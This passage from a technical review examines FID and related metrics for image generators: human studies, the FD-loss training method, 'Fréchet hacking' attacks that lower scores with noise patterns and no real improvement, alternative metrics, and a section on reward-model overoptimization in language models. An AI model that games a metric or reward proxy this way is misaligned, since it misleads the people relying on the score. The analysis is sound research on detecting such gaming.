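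Participants called faces real more often as FID fell. In the fitted model, each additional FID point lowered the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. People also took longer to reject faces from the better stages, which suggests they were less sure. Individual judgments varied widely, though, with agreement between participants at only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The team then examined faces for which the participants' answers did not match the FID. Badly generated glasses, odd skin texture and subtle errors around the eyes made faces look fake even when they came from a stage with a low FID, while convincing glasses made faces from weaker stages look real. Nierula and colleagues conclude that FID systematically misses small flaws that people care about.

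That conclusion needs qualifying because FID is calculated for a set of images, not a single face. All 30 faces from one stage were assigned the same FID, so some were bound to look better or worse than that score would imply. Showing that FID is insensitive to glasses or skin would require changing only that feature across a whole set and measuring how little FID moved. The experiment better supports the view of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is reliable for following a single training run. The conflict over Projected FastGAN arose between two different designs, which this experiment did not compare.

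The participants also judged the best generated faces to be real more often, on average, than the photographs. The researchers had used truncation, which makes generated faces cleaner and more typical but less varied. People who judge single faces quickly cannot detect this loss of variety, but FID is sensitive to it.

### Generators with a better FID than real photographs

On ImageNet, some generators now get better FIDs than real photographs do. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Twelve earlier generators scored below that in the same evaluation, although people can still tell generated images from real ones.

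To investigate this, the researchers introduced a ratio that they call FDr. For any network, it is

FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

A value of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as new photographs are. FDr6 averages this ratio over six networks: two classifiers (Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt), two networks that learned from images without labels (DINOv2 and MAE), and two that learned from images with text (SigLIP2 and CLIP).

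RAE-XL, which the previous section called DiTᴰᴴ-XL, has an FID of 1.16, well below the validation photographs' 1.68. Its ratio for Inception-v3 is therefore 0.69. But its FDr6 is 3.26, so its ratios for the other five networks average about 3.8.

A generator can come closer to the training set than new photographs from the same source, perhaps because the training and validation photographs differ systematically. Sampling error probably accounts for less than half of the validation photographs' FID of 1.68, if it is similar to the 0.7 estimated for LlamaGen GPT-B, and the rest suggests such a difference. Sampling error cannot explain the generator's lower FID, since the generated and validation sets both contain 50,000 images.

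A likely source of that difference is Inception-v3, which learned from the training photographs. The Inception Scores in the BigGAN paper showed that it is more confident about those photographs than about new ones, so its features for the two sets must differ somewhat. A generator trained on the same photographs can reproduce their features, which gives its images an advantage over new photographs. Guidance can add to that advantage by making the images clearer examples of their classes.

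Developers also tune guidance and choose among saved versions of a model by measuring FID against the training set, which brings the statistics of the generated images closer to those of the training images. In the extreme case, a generator that returned random training photographs would differ from the training set only by sampling error, so it would also score a better FID than the validation photographs. An FID below 1.68 therefore does not mean that generated images look more real than photographs.

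The same reasoning affects how to read FDr6. If a network has not learned the training photographs in this way, validation photographs will be very close to the training set, and dividing by that small distance turns moderate flaws into large ratios. The ratios for pMF-B, a small one-step generator, fit this explanation:

| Network | FDr of pMF-B |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.98 |
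| DINOv2 | 10.13 |
| MAE | 13.81 |
| CLIP | 23.30 |
| SigLIP2 | 31.03 |

The two classifiers give ratios near 2, and the other four give ratios above 10. CLIP and SigLIP2 account for two-thirds of the sum behind the average of 13.70. The Fréchet distance is a squared distance, and no one has calibrated the ratio against human judgments, so an FDr6 of 3.26 does not mean that images look 3.26 times worse than photographs.

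### How much of the progress on FID is real

FDr6 is still useful for checking whether an improvement in FID extends to other networks. The table gives results from the same evaluation:

| Images | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 1.42 | 5.45 |
| Drift-L (pixel version) | 1.43 | 10.51 |
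| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 5.01 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 8.44 |

The gains from SiT-XL/2 to REPA and then REPA-E, which build on the same design, look like real progress. FID fell by 45%, and FDr6, the broader measure, fell by 64%. Larger versions of the same generator usually improved on both measures too. For JiT, which generates pixels directly, moving from the large to the huge model lowered FID from 2.59 to 1.97 and FDr6 from 10.73 to 7.66.

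Comparisons between different designs are less dependable. Drift-L and SiT-XL/2 with REPA have almost the same FID, but Drift-L's FDr6 is nearly twice as high. PixNerd-XL has a much worse FID than Drift-L but less than half its FDr6. The three generators with the lowest FIDs rank in the opposite order by FDr6, and the FID gap between RAE-XL and REPA-E is smaller than the usual difference between training seeds.

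Across the 22 generator settings in the evaluation that were not trained on the Fréchet distance, the rank correlation between FID and FDr6 is about 0.65, or about 0.82 without the two versions of Drift-L. Much of the progress on FID therefore also appears when other networks are used to measure it, which would be unlikely if the field had mainly been learning to reproduce details such as seat belts. This agrees with the visible improvement in the images from Dufour and colleagues.

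However, REPA and RAE-XL learned from DINOv2, one of the six networks averaged in FDr6, so part of their advantage over SiT-XL/2 on that metric could come from matching DINOv2's features. Leaving DINOv2 out of the comparison would reduce this problem, though related networks might still share some of its biases. Human judgments would be more direct evidence of quality, and in the same paper's preference study, people still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator tested.

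## Training a generator directly on FID

Developers who tune guidance or choose checkpoints by FID optimise it only indirectly. Since April 2026 they have also been able to use it as a training loss, called FD-loss, so that gradient descent changes the generator's weights to lower the score. One-step generators trained this way have reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, less than half the 1.68 of real validation photographs. In some clear cases, FID has improved while other measures of the same images have got worse.

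### Why FID seemed impractical as a loss

FID is differentiable, so the main obstacle to training on it was the number of images it requires. A reliable estimate takes about 50,000, but a training step usually uses between 64 and 1,024. Backpropagating through 50,000 images at every step would take more memory and time than most teams have.

The formula itself was also slow to compute. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured about 12 seconds per training step for a batch of 128 images, mostly spent on the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. They noticed that FID needs only the trace of that root. The covariance of 128 images can be written as CCᵀ, where C has 2,048 rows and 128 columns, and the nonzero eigenvalues of CCᵀΣ₂ are the same as those of the much smaller matrix CᵀΣ₂C. So

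Tr( (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ) = Σ √λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix. This cut the time to 0.23 seconds and saved about 13 days over 100,000 steps.

They then added FID to the usual loss of three GANs and trained each version three times:

| GAN | Dataset | FID without the extra loss | FID with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | CIFAR-10 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| DCGAN | CelebA | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 129.5 | 97.6 |

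The generators were trained against statistics from the training images, but these scores use validation images, so the gains do not come from fitting one particular reference sample.

To see how training on FID changed the images, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj discarded a pretrained BigGAN's discriminator and trained its generator on FID alone. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a dog without a head gained one, but some dogs ended up with two heads. They suggest that if one Inception feature responds to heads, the mean term in FID penalises a generator for showing too few heads on average but does not account for whether two heads belong to the same dog.

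Other generators failed more visibly when trained on FID. Glow, which never had a discriminator, developed unrealistic artifacts, and so did SNGAN when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps. They suspect that the discriminator had been detecting and penalising such artifacts. They trained only BigGAN's first two layers and kept the noise vectors fixed, which may be why it avoided the worst artifacts.

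### How a small batch distorts the target

A small batch makes FID noisy, and it also moves the minimum. Take d uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1 in the real images and σ in the generated ones, and equal means. If a batch of N images is much smaller than d, the measured distance is roughly

d(1 + σ²) − 2σ√(dN)

With d = 2,048 and N = 128, the square root is 512. A generator with the correct spread, σ = 1, has a measured FID of 4,096 − 1,024 = 3,072. A generator with σ = 0.25 has a measured FID of 2,176 − 256 = 1,920, which is the lowest possible value. Training on batches of this size therefore pushes the generator towards a quarter of the correct spread. Real Inception features are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the loss still favours too little variety.

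SNGAN could improve despite this bias because it started from an FID of 22 and kept its discriminator. A stronger generator has less room to improve. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that training the one-step generator pMF-B on the Fréchet distance of single batches of 1,024 images raised its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. FDr6, the average ratio over six networks, rose from 13.70 to 17.06.

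### The FD-loss algorithm

FD-loss separates the number of images behind the statistics from the number that receive gradients. The developer starts with a trained generator and computes the mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ of the real features once. Training then needs no further real images. In the version that worked best, it runs as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their mean feature vector μ and second moment M, the average of f fᵀ over all feature vectors f.
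2. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images and compute the same two averages for the batch.
3. Blend them into the running averages: μ ← βμ + (1 − β)μ_batch, and likewise for M, with β = 0.999.
4. Recover the covariance as Σ = M − μμᵀ and compute the Fréchet distance between (μ, Σ) and (μᵣ, Σᵣ).
5. Send the gradient back through the current batch only, treating the old averages as constants, and update the generator's weights.
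6. Store the new averages and return to step 2.

The gradient shows how each image in the batch should change to bring the whole population's statistics closer to the real ones. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a movement in feature space, in which each feature vector z moves towards T(z), its destination when the generated Gaussian is transported onto the real one. In the one-feature example from the first section, the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, so T(z) = 1.25(z − 0.5). An image with a feature value of 1.3 moves towards 1.0, and an image at −0.3 moves towards −1.0, which corrects both the mean and the spread. The direction depends only on the features and the overall statistics, not on whether the pixel changes make a picture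 look better.

The team also tried a queue, which stores the features of the most recent images and computes the statistics from all of them. These are the results for pMF-B after 50 epochs of training on Inception-v3 features:

| Source of the generated statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before FD-loss | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 images | 1.05 | 11.89 |
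| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running averages, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |

The team attributes the poor result at 500,000 to stale features from earlier versions of the generator, but age alone cannot explain it. With β = 0.999, the average contribution to the running statistics is about 1,000 batches old, compared with about 240 in the longest queue. The run at 500,000 was an early warning, because its FID was far better than the original generator's but its FDr6 was worse.

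### An FID of 0.72

After 100 epochs of training on Inception-v3 features, the FID of pMF-H, the largest version of the generator, fell from 2.29 to 0.72. Its FDr6 fell from 6.87 to 4.86, so it also improved when measured with other networks, though by less.

Part of the gain came from more varied images. Before training, pMF-B had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.52, while the validation photographs had 0.75 and 0.66. Its images were individually typical but covered too little of the real range. Training with FD-loss changed its scores to 0.76 and 0.67, almost the same as the photographs. Precision and recall are also computed from network features, so they are not fully independent evidence, but FID should reward this kind of correction.

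After the same training, nine generators (three sizes from each of three families) had FIDs between 0.72 and 0.79, but their FDr6 ranged from 4.86 to 22.48. The FIDs were too close to tell the generators apart, possibly because they were mostly sampling error. If the sampling error at 50,000 images is close to the 0.7 estimated for LlamaGen GPT-B, it accounts for nearly all of a score of 0.72.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had already recommended in 2020 that researchers label every model trained on FID, so that comparisons stay fair. Park, Kim and colleagues go further in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) and exclude the model that scored 0.72 from their comparison because it optimised the Fréchet distance directly. They claim the best FID among the remaining one-step generators, 1.19.

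Leaving out such models does not remove every overlap between training and scoring. Park and colleagues trained their generator partly on features from ConvNeXt, which is an image classifier like Inception-v3. When the FD-loss team trained pMF-B on ConvNeXt features alone, without using Inception-v3, its FID halved from 3.31 to 1.64.

### Training on other networks

FD-loss works with the features of any differentiable network, so the team could test whether the generator with the lowest FID also makes the best pictures. They trained pMF-B separately on five networks. FDr6 includes the network used in training, which flatters each result, so the last column shows the change in the average ratio over the other five:

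| Network used in training | FID | FDr6 | Change over the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | −20% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | −37% |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | −32% |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | −43% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | −38% |

Training on each network's features produced improvements that carried over to the other networks on average, but the improvements from Inception-v3 carried over least. Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled FID but cut FDr6 by 57%.

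The team judged that all the trained versions looked better than the original, but that the version with an FID of 0.81 did not have the best images. They saw better object structure in the versions trained on newer networks. The human study did not compare these versions, so these judgments come from the team's own viewing of sample images.

Some of the increase in FID to 7.71 after SigLIP2 training could still reflect a real loss of variety, which people judging single images would not notice. That generator's Inception Score was 399, compared with 232 for the validation photographs and 255 for the original generator. Strong guidance also raises the Inception Score, and it worsens FID by reducing variety.

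### When training on Inception-v3 made FDr6 worse

The largest conflict between FID and FDr6 came from JiT, a family of generators that normally builds an image in 50 denoising steps and evaluates the network 200 times along the way. The team ran JiT for a single evaluation and trained it with FD-loss to make usable images that way. The table shows FID / FDr6 after 100 epochs. "Three networks" means SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together:

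| Generator | Before FD-loss | Inception-v3 only | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 / 15.65 | 0.76 / 22.48 | 1.00 / 5.53 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 / 10.73 | 0.73 / 12.75 | 0.77 / 3.24 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 / 7.66 | 0.72 / 10.18 | 0.75 / 2.65 |
| pMF-B | 3.31 / 13.70 | 0.77 / 10.66 | 0.85 / 3.50 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 / 9.09 | 0.73 / 6.19 | 0.78 / 2.09 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 / 6.87 | 0.72 / 4.86 | 0.77 / 1.89 |

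Training JiT-B on Inception-v3 alone produced a one-step version with an FID 80% lower than the 200-evaluation original's, but an FDr6 44% higher (lower is better on both metrics).

In the table, the finished one-step generator scores better than the multi-step original on Inception-v3 but worse on average over the six networks. This does not mean that FD-loss spoiled good images, because the original's scores come from the full 200 evaluations, whereas training started from the output of a single one. That output is close to useless: JiT-L has an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215 with one evaluation. Training on Inception-v3 improved both measures enormously from there.

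After 50 epochs, JiT-L's ratio had improved over the 50-step original's for both classifiers, from 1.54 to 0.46 for Inception-v3 and from 3.49 to 2.57 for ConvNeXt. It nearly doubled for MAE, from 8.07 to 15.28, rose by about a third for SigLIP2, and hardly changed for CLIP. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the same division between ImageNet classifiers and other networks when they resampled StyleGAN2's portraits.

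### Three networks at once

Fréchet distances from different networks have very different scales. For the original pMF-B the distance was 3.31 with Inception-v3, 18.77 with SigLIP2 and 0.59 with MAE, so a plain sum would be mostly SigLIP2. FD-loss therefore divides each distance by its own current value:

L = Σ FDᵢ / ( [FDᵢ] + 0.01 )

The brackets mean that the gradient treats the denominator as a constant. A 10% reduction in distance then counts about the same for every network, unless the distance is so small that the 0.01 matters.

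Compared with training on Inception-v3 alone, adding SigLIP2 and MAE raised FID by at most 0.24 points across the six generators in the table and cut FDr6 by 61% to 75%. However, training now used three of the six networks in FDr6. *AdvFD* gives the average over the other three, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For pMF-B, this average fell from 11.82 to 4.49, or 62%, while FDr6 fell by 74%. For JiT-B, the average fell by 44% and FDr6 by 65%. Most, but not all, of the improvement carried over to networks that training had not used.

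After JiT-H was trained on the three networks, its ratios for those networks averaged 0.85, so by their measure its images were closer to the training set than real validation photographs were. The same contradiction had appeared with FID. The ratios for the three unused networks averaged 4.44, and the ratio for CLIP was 10.37, so a wide gap remained between the two groups.

The loss also pulls generated images towards the reference set, whatever its style. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to work in one step. Its images tended towards photorealism when the reference set was three million web photographs, and took on a stylised look when the set was 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o. A low Fréchet distance means that the generated images resemble the reference set, which implies realism only if the reference images are photographs.

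### The human study

The team worried that FDr6 might be only a broader measure that a generator could still exploit, so they also ran a human study. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a participant compared two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. One set of comparisons paired images from a generator trained on the three networks with images from its original version, using the same starting noise. The other set paired a generator's images with real validation photographs.

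Participants preferred the trained version to the original in all three families, including JiT, where the trained version made each image in one evaluation and the original used 200. pMF-H did best against photographs, but participants still preferred the photographs.

This is the strongest evidence that training on a Fréchet distance can improve images, because the votes don't depend on any network. But it covers only the three-network versions, so it doesn't show whether training on Inception-v3 alone helps or harms. Every generator also ran at the settings that gave it the best FID. For the originals, those settings may use weaker guidance than people would choose to get the best-looking images, and stronger guidance might have narrowed the gap.

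### Two experiments on Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD*, published four months after FD-loss, reports two experiments that isolate Fréchet hacking. In Fréchet hacking, the distance the generator is trained on keeps improving while image quality or the distance in other feature spaces stagnates or worsens.

In one experiment, the generator pMF-B was frozen and a single noise pattern was trained to be added to all its images, with FID as the only training signal. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 and left high-frequency artifacts that are easy to see in the published samples. This FID is better than the 2.72 of pMF-L, a version of the generator with about three and a half times as many parameters.

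Earlier attacks, such as those of Alfarra and colleagues, could adjust each image separately. This one applies the same pattern to every image, so it cannot repair flaws in individual images. The paper does not establish which features the pattern changes. The pattern may imitate fine texture that the generator's images lack, much as light JPEG compression improved the FID of StyleGAN2's churches.

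The other experiment followed JiT-B while it trained on Inception-v3 features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. A developer watching only FID would have seen steady progress. These steps correspond to epochs 40 to 60, well within FD-loss's usual 100-epoch schedule, so the divergence does not require an unusually long run.

Those figures come from one run of a small generator, with one outside network and no error bars. Longer training doesn't always have this effect. In the FD-loss paper, pMF-B and JiT-L both had slightly better FID after 100-epoch runs than after 50-epoch runs, and FDr6, the broader measure, did not get worse. FDr6 was 10.81 after 50 epochs and 10.66 after 100 for pMF-B, and 12.86 and 12.75 for JiT-L.

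In another *AdvFD* experiment, training JiT-B on three networks for longer than the standard schedule worsened FID from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. This looks more like unstable training than hacking, because Fréchet hacking should keep lowering the distances on the trained-on networks. The average over the three unused networks barely moved, from 8.45 to 8.63, so the average over the three trained-on networks must have risen from about 2.6 to 6.8.

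In a deliberate stress test, the FD-loss team trained pMF-B to over-optimise Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, at 100 times the usual learning rate. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts. Its FDr6 was 50.66, compared with 8.44 for SiT-XL/2, an ordinary diffusion model with nearly the same FID (2.12).

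### Why the same loss first helps and later harms

At the start of training, a generator has large faults, such as too little variety, missing parts or, for JiT in a single step, no recognisable image. Correcting these improves almost any reasonable measure, so the Inception distance, the CLIP distance and the number of complaints from human viewers fall together. Other differences from real images affect only the Inception statistics, and the generator can sometimes remove them by adding a texture that people dislike. The gradient includes both kinds of change from the start, but while the large faults remain, correcting them outweighs the harm from the added texture.

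A made-up example with two quantities shows the reversal. Let s be a structural fault that every measure penalises, and let t be the strength of an artifact. Inception's statistics match the real ones best at t = 1, but an outside judge prefers t = 0. The trained-on distance is s² + (1 − t)², and the outside judge's measure is s² + t². Lower is better for both. Gradient descent on the trained-on distance shrinks s and 1 − t at the same rate:

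| s | t | Trained-on distance | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The loss function stays the same throughout training, and the distance used for training keeps falling. A measure not used for training improves from 9 to 0.90 and then gets worse, but it still ends far better than it started. Someone who compares only the first and last generators can therefore miss the decline.

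FD-loss divides the distance by its current value, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 produces about as strong a training signal as a fall from 10 to 9. The signal therefore does not weaken as the useful corrections run out, which makes it easier for training to do harm in its later stages.

*AdvFD* attributes the artifacts to the fixed feature space. A network that never changes has permanent blind spots, which a generator can keep exploiting throughout training. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's 2020 GAN experiments fit this account, since artifacts appeared when they removed the discriminator, which had been adapting to the generator. As a remedy, *AdvFD* proposes training the feature network alongside the generator.

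Another cause could be that FID uses only means and covariances, which Zhang and colleagues partly tested. They trained pMF-B on Inception-v3 features for ten epochs with a different loss that models the features as a mixture of Gaussians, which captures more of the distribution's shape. Using 16 Gaussians instead of one lowered FID from 1.95 to 1.46 and the average ratio over the five networks not used in training from 15.04 to 13.41. The original generator's average over those five was about 16. The richer description helped, but most of the distance in the other networks remained, which suggests that the network is the larger problem.

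The formula matters more when training uses several networks. With the same three networks as FD-loss, the mixture method brought pMF-H to an FID of 1.07, worse than FD-loss's 0.77. But its average over the three unused networks was better, at 1.88 compared with 2.69 for FD-loss. Choosing between the two by FID would have favored FD-loss, whose generator was further from the real images in every average over unused networks.

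### Overoptimization of reward models

Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall when training language models to score well on a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model so that they could compare the score being optimised with the score that was supposed to matter.

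They related the gold score to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised language model and the original. If d is the square root of that divergence, the score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). The peak therefore comes at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

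*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the idea with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly: by this formula, doubling it would take M⁴ comparisons instead of M.

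The rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. Harm depends on whether optimisation favours the errors. The learned noise pattern shows that optimising FID can do this, but the longer runs of pMF-B and JiT-L show that harm need not appear within 100 epochs.

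Image researchers have no equivalent of the gold score. The CLIP distance that rose during JiT-B's training is also a learned measure, and the human study tested only finished generators. Nobody has yet shown people images from successive stages of FD-loss training to see when they start to prefer the earlier ones.

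## Whether a different judge is harder to game

An attacker can game FID through its formula, which compares only means and covariances, or through Inception-v3, which can give very different images nearly the same features. The proposed remedies change the formula or the network, score images with a second network kept out of training, train the judging network alongside the generator, or use human judges. A score may measure image quality well, getting steadily worse as images get worse, and still fail when someone optimises against it. Researchers have tested how well most of the remedies measure quality, but have tested only a few against an optimiser that targets them.

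### Statistics beyond the mean and covariance

*MIND*, short for Monge Inception Distance, keeps the Inception features but compares their whole distribution, one direction at a time. For each direction in the feature space, it reduces every image to a single number, the sum of the image's features weighted by the direction's components. It sorts these numbers for the real and the generated images, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If the real values are 1, 4 and 6 and the generated ones are 2, 3 and 9, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 9, which average about 3.7. No other pairing gives a smaller average in one dimension, so this average is the exact squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets of numbers. MIND averages this distance over as many as 1,000 random directions and multiplies the result by three times the number of features, which brings the values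 close to those of FID.

When all directions are included, MIND is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In tests on small ImageNet pictures, MIND could distinguish a generator's output from photographs with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND also correlates closely with FID during training, which makes it a convenient replacement but suggests that it shares FID's sensitivity to ImageNet classes. KID, which also uses Inception features, fell along with FID when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues resampled StyleGAN2's portraits.

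The moment-matching attack by Berthet and colleagues used invisible changes to cut FID to 11.2% of its starting value and MIND to 31.1%. Like MIND, a distance with a Gaussian kernel is in theory zero only for identical distributions, but it fell to 12.2%. So this guarantee does not prevent large reductions in the score. The attack targeted the mean and covariance, and one that targeted MIND itself would probably reduce it further. The sorting in MIND would not prevent such an attack, because an optimiser can hold the order fixed for each step and follow the gradient of the paired differences.

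Chen's alternative, ZID, uses the similarity between every pair of images in the combined real and generated sets. It adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones, and forms two quantities:

- a weighted sum of the two totals, which rises when each set resembles itself more than it resembles the other
- the difference between the totals, which shows whether the generated images are more or less spread out than the real ones

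*What FID Hides* standardises both by comparing them with their values when the labels "real" and "generated" are assigned at random. It uses three definitions of similarity, one based on ranks and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths, so there are six standardised numbers. Each becomes a probability r, the chance that a normal variable would be at least that extreme. With the probabilities sorted from smallest to largest,

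ZID = −ln min( 6r₍ᵢ₎ / i )

where the minimum runs over i = 1 to 6, and ZID is 0 if that minimum exceeds 1. A single number 5 standard deviations from its expected value gives a ZID of about 12.6 even if the other five are unremarkable. If all six are that extreme, the score is about 14.4. One strong signal is therefore enough, and the others cannot cancel it.

To test ZID, Chen altered real CIFAR-10 features by increasing amounts and checked how often each score ranked a strong alteration as worse than a mild one. Guessing would be right half the time:

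| Alteration | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Reduced variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Skewness, with mean and covariance restored | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Kurtosis, with mean and covariance restored | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Separate clusters, with mean and covariance restored | 55% | 59% | 83% |

FID's 27% for reduced variety comes from a test with only 200 images in each set, where the small-sample bias favours less varied generators. With 5,000 StyleGAN2-ADA portraits, FID ranked the levels of truncation correctly. In a separate test with 200 images, MIND detected a loss of variety in 18% of trials and ZID in 97%, but they were about equally good at detecting a shifted mean (93% and 91%).

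The sign of the difference between the totals is also useful. When Chen varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet diffusion model, FID and ZID were both best at a scale of 2. FID was higher on both sides of that scale, while ZID's sign showed that the images were too spread out at 1 and too similar at 4 and 8. But ZID depends heavily on the sample size and setup, so scores from different papers would be hard to compare. Strongly truncated portraits, for example, scored 1.4 million with 5,000 images.

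ZID caught Chen's noise images, which targeted only FID's two moments, but neither ZID nor MIND can detect noise whose features match those of photographs. For MIND the limit is easy to calculate. If v is the difference between two lists of features, the average of (u·v)² over random directions is ‖v‖² divided by the number of features. Sorting gives the cheapest pairing in each direction, so any other pairing sets an upper limit:

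MIND ≤ 3 × average of ‖f(x) − f(xᵣ)‖²

The noise from Alfarra and colleagues lowers this limit in the same way as it lowers the limit on FID.

### Features from CLIP and DINOv2

Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) changed both the network and the statistic in *Rethinking FID*. Their score, CMMD, compares CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are generated images, y and y′ are real ones, and k(a, b) is close to 1 when the features of a and b are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The result is large when images resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. CLIP learned from captions that mention far more than 1,000 kinds of object, so its features may capture content that an ImageNet classifier can ignore.

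When Jayasumana and colleagues distorted images by increasing amounts, CMMD ranked the sets correctly and FID did not. They also found cases in which FID contradicted human raters. These results support CMMD as a measuring tool but do not show how well it resists attack. CLIP is differentiable, so an attacker could try to match its features with noise, as with Inception-v3. The version of CLIP also matters, since Stein and colleagues found that distances from a small version agreed poorly with human ratings.

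CLIP's training data also limit where the score applies. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated medical scans, argues that CLIP was trained on natural images and isn't specialised enough to judge anatomy and disease. Inception-v3 has a similar problem with portraits, but a missed detail could matter much more in a medical scan.

Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 because its distance agreed much better with the judgments of their 1,000 participants, who had often rated diffusion models more favourably than FID did. Veeramacheneni and colleagues later compared it with FID on Projected FastGAN and on DDGAN, which combines diffusion with GAN training. The last column is the rate at which volunteers took generated images to be more realistic than real ones:

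| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Volunteers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 685.9 | 20.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | DDGAN | 7.64 | 199.8 | 32.5% |
| Crop photographs | Projected FastGAN | 4.68 | 171.6 | 50% |
| Crop photographs | DDGAN | 26.23 | 232.9 | 57% |

On portraits, the DINOv2 distance agreed with the volunteers and FID did not. On photographs of wheat and rye, both distances favoured Projected FastGAN, while the volunteers slightly favoured DDGAN. The team suggests that DINOv2's training set lacked farm images. But the volunteers' results, 50% and 57%, are both close to guessing, and few volunteers are likely to know what a nutrient-starved wheat plant looks like, so their disagreement with DINOv2 is weak evidence that it was wrong.

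In a second study, which compared versions of Stable Diffusion, volunteers preferred version 3.5, but FID and the DINOv2 distance both ranked the much older version 1.5 higher. The reference images came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and the older model may produce pictures more like them. If so, the DINOv2 distance correctly measured resemblance to the reference set, which was not what the volunteers were judging.

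The team also objects that DINOv2 is slow, processing 53 images per second compared with 526 for Inception-v3. Processing 50,000 images therefore takes about 16 minutes instead of a minute and a half. The extra time is a nuisance during training but matters little for a final evaluation.

Retraining Inception-v3 can change how the Fréchet distance ranks generators. Veeramacheneni and colleagues trained the same architecture to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces and recomputed the distance. On celebrity portraits, DDGAN scored better (3.15) than Projected FastGAN (5.60), reversing their order under ordinary FID. On FFHQ, the ranking of Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 reversed in the same way. The formula had not changed, so the new training must account for the reversals. Retraining did not help with the crop photographs, where only 3,600 labelled images were available.

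Their own wavelet distance, which needs no trained network, would be easy to game. Each wavelet coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, and the distance compares only the means and covariances of the coefficients. Any two sets of images whose pixels have the same means and covariances therefore have a wavelet distance of zero. Random images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of photographs would look like coloured fog but score almost perfectly, with small errors where pixel values fall outside the permitted range.

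In the FD-loss experiments, DINOv2 was a better training target than Inception-v3, and its gains carried over more fully to other networks. Those experiments do not cover an attacker who adjusts pixels freely, who has many more ways to match features without improving the images.

### An Inception network trained to resist attack

Alfarra and colleagues kept the Fréchet distance but replaced Inception-v3 with a version that they had trained on attacked images. During this adversarial training, each image first receives a small change δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible. The network's weights θ then change to reduce that error:

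minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

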